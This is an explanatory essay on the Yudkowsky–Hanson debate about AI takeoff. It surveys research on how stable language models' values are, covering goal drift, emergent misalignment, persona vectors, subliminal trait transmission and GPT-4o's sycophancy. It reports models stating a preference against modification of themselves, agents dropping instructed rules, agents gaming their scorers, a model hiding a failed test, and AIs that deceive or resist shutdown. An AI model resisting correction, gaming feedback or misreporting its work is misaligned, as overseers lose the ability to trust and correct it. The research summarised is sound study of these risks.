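At Jane Street, Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which exchange genes among their own members but not with other species. Each project wrote its own code and borrowed little. He had argued in 2008 that this would continue because AIs with different designs would represent the world differently. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would form separate concepts of it and build further thoughts on those concepts, as if each were writing in a private language. Even two AIs with the same source code would need a special way to share what they had learned.

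Hanson expected the variety of AI approaches to disappear. New technologies usually begin in a confusing range of forms, such as early steam-powered cars, and then settle on one that later seems obvious. After that, firms compete over smaller differences and can use one another's improvements. He thought AI seemed different only because academics were writing papers and not yet selling products.

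They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson said that software firms move to Silicon Valley knowing that departing employees will take ideas with them, because they expect to gain as much from other firms' leaks. He also argued that if one team has thirty insights its rival lacks, the rival probably has thirty of its own. Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency keeps its secrets. He said his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish.

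Hanson conceded that the outcome could be different if only one insight mattered, because a single team might then have it for a while. He doubted that a modest lead in ordinary business would become total control. Yudkowsky mentioned Shulman's view that whoever sold ems that ran 10% faster would take the whole market, but also a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others and the less productive ones still took ten years to close. He accepted that Shulman's view did not hold in real markets, though he blamed their inefficiency.

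### What happened to the two pictures

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, scores predictions from the book that events had since tested. It sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, which by then held some 25 million hand-entered axioms and played no part in the leading AI systems, and on his guess that AI would come before ems. It credits Hanson on shared designs, shared improvements and the importance of computing power, and puts him slightly ahead overall.

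Designs have converged, and most leading systems now use the transformer, a type of neural network that handles text, images and sound. An improvement made for one purpose therefore often helps with the others, which counts against Yudkowsky's comparison with species. It is less clear how well what one system has learned can be reused in another. Engineers can attach a language model to a vision model, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers. But several commenters on the scorecard objected that averaging usually works only if the networks started from the same point and trained together for a while. One thought developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

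Yudkowsky was badly wrong about computing power. He estimated in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's if someone found the right program. But modern AI took off in 2012, when researchers trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on graphics chips that made a much larger network practical. From then until 2020, the computing power used in major training runs doubled about every six months. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which describes the next decade fairly well.

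The dispute over content is harder to settle because the evidence partly supports both sides. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. He insisted that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity had already learned. Developers later trained networks of fairly simple design on enormous amounts of human writing, and the networks learned the content without anyone entering it by hand. Hanson was right that inherited knowledge mattered, but wrong about how hard it would be to transfer. Yudkowsky came closer on the method, since he had said that a small group of programmer-teachers and later "a huge pool of e-data" would be enough, but he had imagined a mind that needed far less data.

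This matters for locality because text is available to everyone. A project that can learn from most of the public internet doesn't have to buy content from a network of specialised firms, contrary to what Hanson expected. It does need a great deal of computing power, which rules out Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team in a basement. The result so far is a handful of large developers, each training general-purpose models. Yudkowsky seems to have been right to doubt that AIs would remain narrow specialists. He thought an AI able to do biology research could learn many other jobs, much as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs.

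### What the two men concluded

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) claimed some early vindication from a program by the AI company DeepMind. It learned the board game Go without studying any human games, which showed that centuries of human Go knowledge were unnecessary. It used one neural network where its predecessor had used two, ran on four of Google's specialized chips and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky noted that in about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all of them, without the kind of self-improvement he had argued about. He had lost money betting against progress that fast. He admitted that Go was a closed world that suited self-play and that the program was not a general intelligence.

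Hanson replied that the program was one more simple and powerful tool, like methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Software engineers have many such tools and still solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways, so he didn't think people could learn much from one more. In *How Different AGI Software*, his response to an earlier claim by Yudkowsky about Go, he had argued that single innovations occasionally make a big difference to a product, but that most of the value comes from many small ones. In 2017 he added that the best evidence would be the actual complexity of strong, broad systems. The human brain was the only clear example, and he said that artificial systems would provide more evidence when they arrived.

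Today's models are much closer to what he had in mind. The code that defines a transformer is short, but training produces billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky can cite the short code in support of his view, and Hanson can cite the complexity of the numbers. But a short program produced those numbers from data, so Hanson's warning that engineers would have to manage all the complexity themselves looks mistaken.

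The Go program was also a poor guide to how later AI systems would learn. One commenter on the 2023 scorecard observed that the most useful AI systems relied heavily on imitating human experts, and that games had been the exception. Models now also find results that no person had found, but they first learn from an enormous record of human work.

By late 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had favored his side of the debate even more strongly than he had predicted. In his view, general abilities had needed surprisingly little architectural complexity and had grown surprisingly fast with more computing power. But he saw that this weakened part of his forecast, because if developers could reach human-level abilities just by building larger systems, the world might spend a while with powerful AIs before any foom began. He now distinguished a "slide", in which abilities grow because people scale up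 their systems, from the "fall" that comes once an AI can sustain its own improvement. He remained confident about the fall, but not about how fast the slide would be or where it would end.

In December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that it was possible, though unlikely, that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it couldn't do much to improve itself. He said this would count against him "to some degree". The years of scaling since then look a lot like this. He also said that such an AI should not be able to continue smoothly past the smartest humans without an intelligence explosion. Current models are far above people at some tasks and below them at others, so it isn't clear whether the test of this second prediction has begun.

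### How far apart the developers are now

In late 2026, several companies have models near the state of the art. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and alter, are some months behind them. Engineers outside the leading companies can therefore study and build on systems that would have led the field not long ago.

AI has improved enormously since 2012, and rivals have kept catching up with each new leader. This is much nearer to Hanson's picture than to a single project racing ahead of the world, and it is evidence against the view that one clever team is likely to win before anyone else notices. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because it comes only from models that the public can use. Leading developers have stronger models that they have not released, so one of them could be further ahead than its public models suggest.

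### Why a small lead could grow

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast abilities are growing. Hanson himself made this point at Jane Street, when he said a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. If the leader's abilities double every T months and a rival follows the same path L months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T).

| Time for abilities to double | Advantage from a six-month lead |
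|---|---|
| One year | 1.4 times |
| Three months | 4 times |
| One month | 64 times |
| One week | about 67 million times |

A six-month lead could therefore make one developer unbeatable during a takeoff, even if it leaves developers nearly equal today. Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that one project would be more likely to end up alone in the lead if AI went from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability more quickly and nothing else sped up.

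Hanson could reply that leaks would speed up too. If rivals needed only a week to copy each advance, even a leader whose capabilities doubled weekly would be only twice as capable as they were. But many of the leaks he described happen at human speed, when people change jobs or talk at conferences. A developer whose AIs did most of the research could make many advances before any employee left. It could also keep its best model inside the company, so that rivals couldn't learn from its answers. The present spread of developers reflects how fast ideas leak when people do much of the work, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen if AIs did most of it.

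A new kind of AI could also give one team the lead. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that some future design, unlike today's language models, might go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent after at most about 30 person-years of research. The team behind it could then pull ahead before anyone else took the approach seriously, even if its AI never improved itself. If that is right, the long race between language-model developers has almost no bearing on whether one system ends up dominant. But Hanson's lesson from Engelbart, that a few big insights are not enough without thousands of small ones, also applies here. So far, AI has needed both, along with computing power that an obscure team would struggle to buy.

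The number of leading systems could also fall without any takeoff. Governments might sign a treaty to merge their countries' projects or let only one continue, which could create a singleton with no rivals. The treaty would not make the singleton's values stable. If it ran on models like today's, each retraining might still change their values.

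## How firmly a trained model holds its values

Retraining can change a model's values only if it already has some. Researchers have to infer a language model's values from its behaviour, because none of the billions of numbers in the model, called its *weights*, is labelled as a goal.

The easiest evidence to collect is a *stated preference*, the answer a model gives when asked what it wants. A long series of choices is more useful because it can show whether the answers are consistent, as they would be if the model had settled priorities. Developers also train a model to act as a particular character, usually an honest and helpful assistant, and that character should show in ordinary work where nobody has mentioned values. These kinds of evidence can conflict, since a model might say it values honesty, choose honesty in a questionnaire, and then hide a failed test while writing software.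 Yudkowsky's forecast was about the criterion an AI uses to search for actions, so a model's statements about itself have little bearing on the forecast unless the model also acts on them.

Models also pursue goals they are given in instructions. If a company tells a model to maximise a fund's profits, that goal is more like an employee's orders than the employee's values. Some of the best-known experiments on drift test goals of this kind.

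A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same, because it also depends on the text the model is given, its *context*. This includes the operator's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the work so far, and any notes saved from earlier sessions. Clearing the context restores the original behaviour. Further training changes the weights, and the effect lasts until someone trains the model again or returns to an earlier saved copy.

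### Whether a model's choices fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large models already have value systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), picking the numbers that best predicted the choices. In this scheme, the probability that a model chooses x over y is

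Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

The utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models had one in fewer than 1%. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

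Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the more it tended to dislike the reversals that mattered most to it. The goal-preservation argument predicts this, but it is only a stated preference, and the researchers cautioned that it did not show models resisting any change. They then retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in scenarios outside the training examples. A system that prefers to keep its values even though its developers can still rewrite them fits the period before Yudkowsky's freeze, but these results don't show whether the freeze will come.

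The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose the midpoint for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, the unequal preferences returned. They also gave five models 180 questions from opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

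The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o has no bias. An employer who calls two candidates equal but picks the man whenever forced to choose is still biased. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny its preferences if asked directly. But a model that valued one life as much as ten others would probably not call the lives equal every time, unless training had taught it to hide the difference. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the size of the exchange rate than on the existence of a preference.

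Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) objected that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and tested whether the preferences carried over to new cases. A model that prefers protecting a forest to building a museum, for example, should also prefer protecting a better forest to building the same museum. They made 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome ranked from worst to best, and had the model choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A ladder passed against an alternative if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

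Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions on the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Yet they sometimes favoured the better of two forests less than the worse one when each was compared with a museum. This is the sort of loop that costs Omohundro's traveller $30 each time around.

Larger models did not reliably do better. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best, and letting a model reason in writing before it answered made a large difference.

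| GPT-5.4 version | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A single small dip fails a ladder, and most of the failures were local dips in a pattern that otherwise went the right way. But a model that chose the museum every time would pass, because its rate of choosing the museum would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices changed unusually little from one step to the next, so it may not be the most coherent model of the group.

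Reasoning made the models more consistent, which gives some support to Omohundro's view that a system able to examine its own choices would remove the inconsistencies. The gains were smallest for religion and personal freedom, where the models were already least consistent. Ajayi and colleagues suggested that the models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in their training text. If so, they have inherited human values and the contradictions in them, much as Hanson expected.

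### The same model in a different setting

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' values change with what they are writing. Five models chose among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of preferences hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate usually differed by a factor of about 1.55 between settings, and by a factor of 2.47 between the two most extreme of the five.

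When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a modification of itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings. A ranking that varies this much between settings is hard to see as a firm desire to keep its values.

The most capable of the five models was the most sensitive to its setting and the smallest was the least sensitive, which we wouldn't expect if values settled as models grew. How much this variation matters depends on how exact values need to be. The 0.96 may reassure someone who wants an AI to prefer curing diseases to starting wars, but Yudkowsky would presumably worry about the exchange rates, because he thought that distorting a single value could ruin the future.

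### Drift during long tasks

An *agent* is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a study of how agents lose track of their goals, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget spent on stocks that fit the assigned goal. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

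When the prompt stated the goal plainly, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to care about nothing else, removed most of the drift. It worked less well when the agents had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs of this kind, but it sometimes failed to sell old ones in the hardest conditions.

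To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one long message that repeated a single word fragment, and the agents drifted much less. When they instead kept the messages to the agents but replaced the agents' replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. They concluded that the agents were mainly copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, which would mean the agents had not come to value profits. However, many of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

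*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with leading models from 2025. Under the original pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably corrected it. In a similar test set in a hospital emergency room, most models recovered, so the weakness depends a good deal on the task.

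In another test, they rewrote the system prompt halfway through and gave the agent the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old one. Claude usually switched once it could reason before acting, which suggests that it had merely been continuing what it was doing rather than protecting its goal.

These experiments test goals given by instructions, so they provide little direct evidence about terminal values, but they do show what happens when instructions conflict with trained character. Arike and colleagues found that their emails worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this conflict more directly by giving coding agents a rule and filling the code with comments opposing it. When told to skip a security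 check for speed, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth of twelve tasks it was breaking the rule in every run. It hardly ever broke the rule when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to abandon rules that harmed privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 instead gave up privacy when the comments praised useful data. The other two models mostly drifted back to values from their training. The goal in their instructions was weak and their trained character was fairly strong, so this drift is some evidence that trained values last. Other researchers have also seen models act to keep their trained preferences without being told to.

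### What memory adds

Drift within a task normally ends with the task. But if an agent keeps notes for later use, one session can affect the next, and its behaviour can change over months while its weights stay the same.

Sometimes the notes lead the agent to apply the wrong person's preferences. An agent that remembers a user's love of bargains might choose the cheapest backup service for a hospital's records. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested eight models in 105 situations where a remembered trait, such as thrift or impatience, should have made no difference. Memories of such traits worsened the agents' actions at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports medium to large shifts in the reasoning that models wrote when giving open-ended advice, and further training reduced the shifts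 without removing them. Both results could occur without any change in the models' own values, because the agents may want to please the user as much as ever but be wrong about how to do it.

Repeated summaries can also distort an agent's memory, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes. A summary could turn a user who "usually" takes cheap flights into one who "always" does, and the next summary would start from that error. These mistakes resemble the copying errors that cause random drift in a culture, but if the original conversations still exist, a designer can have the agent check its memory against them.

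Agents that learn from their successes change in a way closer to selection. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an agent saves the episodes that earned good feedback and looks up similar ones before it acts again. Behaviour that earns good feedback therefore becomes more common in the agent's later work, whether or not anyone wanted it. For example, a customer-service agent that gets top marks whenever it grants a refund will soon have saved many such episodes, and it may grant a refund to a customer who only wanted help with a password.

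*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives some evidence that agents can lose their safety training as they accumulate experience. Some learned to please whoever was scoring them at the expense of the task. In one set of tests, no model behaved unsafely without memory. In a long customer-service test, the agent's safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. Someone who stopped testing after 50 rounds would have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe, much as Yudkowsky warned Hanson. But this result comes from one scenario, and the collapse seems to have followed a specific incident in the agent's experience rather than a gradual build-up.

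### Changing the weights

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a fairly small set of examples, usually to prepare a finished model for a particular job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws also made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and added controls. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.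 One copy trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

The same thing happened to a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the bad examples were doing more than undoing that training. It also happened when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers without giving it any examples to imitate.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was normally active when the model processed toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in the misaligned copies suppressed the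 bad behaviour. The model had apparently learned how such characters talk from its original training text, and fine-tuning on wrong answers made it act more like one.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

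Chen and colleagues' *persona vectors*, also from 2025, are a simpler way to find and adjust a trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words. It compares the network's activity h when the model shows the trait with its activity when it doesn't, and takes the difference between the averages:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it).

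Adding αv to the network's activity while it runs strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative, with no retraining. Developers can also measure how far the activity points along v to see whether fine-tuning has shifted the model's character. If a few such directions control much of a model's character, anyone with access to its internals can change that character easily. This is a problem for the view that today's models have fixed values, but it also gives developers a kind of access to values that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky discussed in 2008.

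### How easily the damage comes undone

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse, at least by OpenAI's measure. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, and further training on about 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original problem, cut the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained after the further training.

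Later work gives reasons to be careful about such quick repairs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that models recovered almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were made similar, the instant recovery largely disappeared, and a model could be pushed into misalignment and out again several times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three standard repairs made misalignment rarer, but particular prompts, including some harmless ones, still triggered it. A model can therefore look repaired in an ordinary test and still be able to take on the other character.

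Emergent misalignment also does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more prone to it, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a November comparison of eight open-weight models, found that susceptibility varied widely. The two newest models, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected, but the others did not improve steadily with release date.

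The finding about size seems to conflict with *Utility Engineering*, which found that larger models were more opposed to changes in their values. Both can be true, because a model can oppose a change without being able to prevent it. Fine-tuning does not require the model's agreement, and these models had no way to inspect the training examples and reject them, which Yudkowsky's freeze requires.

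### Haphazard drift or continuing change

Of these results, emergent misalignment looks most like the early phase of Yudkowsky's forecast, in which changes that improve a system's performance also alter its goals without anyone noticing. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered their new task before they became misaligned, so a developer who checked only the task would have seen nothing wrong with training longer.

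The resemblance is limited, because people chose the training and could undo it. In most cases they could avoid misalignment by stopping early, while losing less than a tenth of the model's performance on the new task. At OpenAI, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model's answers showed any misalignment. This supports Hanson's view that developers could keep track of an AI's values by testing it and going slowly. But Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and they couldn't say how well the method would find a kind that nobody had thought of.

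The changes also seem less random than "drift" implies. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward. Together with the persona features, this suggests that a little training mostly moves a model among characters it has already learned from human writing. These characters could limit how far an AI's values drift, as human nature may do for people. If so, they are a poor safeguard, because many of them are villains. They make a model more likely to adopt a familiar human vice, such as wanting to rob banks, than an alien goal, such as filling the galaxy with paperclips, at least while the training is brief and the model has learned mainly from people.

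For values to keep changing as Hanson expects, the changes must accumulate and spread, and most of the changes in these experiments do neither. A change caused by the setting ends with the essay, and a developer can discard a fine-tuned model that turns out badly. Lasting memory is the best candidate for a source of changes that accumulate and spread, because it lets an agent carry whatever earned approval into later work. A company could restore the original agent by deleting its notes, but it would also lose everything useful the agent had learned, so it would be more reluctant to delete them the longer the agent had worked there.

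## How values pass from one model generation to the next

Deleting an agent's notes removes what it learned while working, but not what its developer trained into it. Some of what the developer trained into it also passes to the model that replaces it, though the two may share no weights. Developers often start a new generation from random weights, and the new model then has to acquire values again from human writing, from a description of the character its developer wants, and increasingly from text that older models wrote.

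### Where a successor's values come from

A new model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of mostly human text. This teaches it how many kinds of people think and talk, including villains, whom it can start to imitate after bad fine-tuning. The developer then trains it to act as one character.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and several *reward signals* score them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's account of how its models should behave.

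In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. In the preface, the company calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. Claude learns the text during training. Before the document was public, a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its core values. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used that description in training. The published constitution is over 35,000 tokens (word fragments) long, more than ten times the length of Claude Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

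Claude also helps to teach its constitution to its successors. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, writes answers that fit it, and ranks possible answers, all of which Anthropic can use to train future versions.

Hanson would recognise this as inheritance, since most of what is passed on comes from humanity's accumulated writing. Successive models learn more from this shared source than from each other, so an odd preference in one generation need not pass to the next. This protection weakens as older models write and grade more of the training material.

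Suppose a model choosing between two otherwise equal answers picks the more flattering one 52% of the time, and each generation inherits the previous one's bias and adds the same amount again. The odds of a flattering choice then grow by a factor of 52/48 per generation. After 20 generations they are about 5 to 1, so the model picks the flattering answer 83% of the time. A written statement of the intended values can prevent this if someone checks every generation against the same text, but only for faults the checker can see.

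The constitution's text also changes. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes that the new version moved away from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles. Anthropic, not the older Claude, chose this revision, so whether it counts as value drift depends on whether one is tracking the company's values or the older model's.

### A trait that passes through numbers

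Developers can read training data and remove whatever they don't want a model to learn, but some traits might still get through. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a second copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. They called the effect *subliminal learning*. Training on numbers from a teacher that had become malicious could make a student malicious too.

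The trait usually did not pass if the student was a different model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why, and a simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change δ to them. On any input, its output will then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. Training the student to reduce half the square of this difference, with a small step of size η, changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

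δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change, or at worst sideways, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. A student that starts with other weights differs from the teacher in countless ways, so it can learn to produce the same numbers without moving towards δ at all.

The theorem covers a single small step, and the movement may be too slight to notice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on a common shortcut in fine-tuning. With LoRA, the trainer leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns an addition to it:

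W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here α sets the size of the addition, and B and A are narrow matrices whose rank r limits its complexity. A love of cats passed best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while a love of dolphins did not pass at any rank. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen model on 10,000 lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student Qwen, one that called it ChatGPT, or no system prompt. The table gives the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves when r was 32. Without fine-tuning, the share was 8.9%.

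| Prompt in fine-tuning | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student model that strongly preferred wolves under one name showed almost no preference for them under another. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. Their evidence is convincing for the fairly small open models they tested. OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on the same shortcut.

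Because this effect requires a shared starting point, a hidden preference could spread more easily among updates of GPT-4o, which are built on the same base model, than from GPT-4o to a new model trained from scratch. The answers that older models openly write and rank don't have this limit, so they probably pass on much more.

### Users and the character of GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 shows that users can have a lot of influence over a model's values, even when developers choose the training signals.

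On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

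OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up like this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, training favours honesty as long as

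0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w),

which means w must be above 4/7, or about 57%. If w starts at 62% and three separate improvements each lower it by two points, any one or two of them will leave honesty ahead. All three together bring w down to 56%, and training begins to favour flattery.

The update passed its review. Most of the automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. After two days of watching the model in ordinary use, the company changed its system prompt on Sunday night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April.

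In August, users pressured OpenAI directly after it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back, and it returned within a week of the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

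OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose it every day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025, and 0.1% of those would be half a million people.

User demand preserved part of GPT-4o's character after the model was gone. OpenAI said that users who wanted the model back had preferred its warmth and conversational style, and that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also credit user feedback for the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant. The company could refuse what users wanted, and in April it did so within days, but it was slower to refuse when users were attached to the model and noticed what they had lost.

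### Selfish or domesticated

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that pressures like these would eventually make AIs selfish. He used "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own traits at others' expense, whether or not the AI has that aim. AIs meet the conditions for evolution by selection: they differ from one another, new ones take after old ones, and people copy and use some more than others. Competing companies and governments will tend to adopt whatever AIs get results, even ones that deceive people or are hard to switch off, because anyone who holds back may lose to a rival who doesn't.

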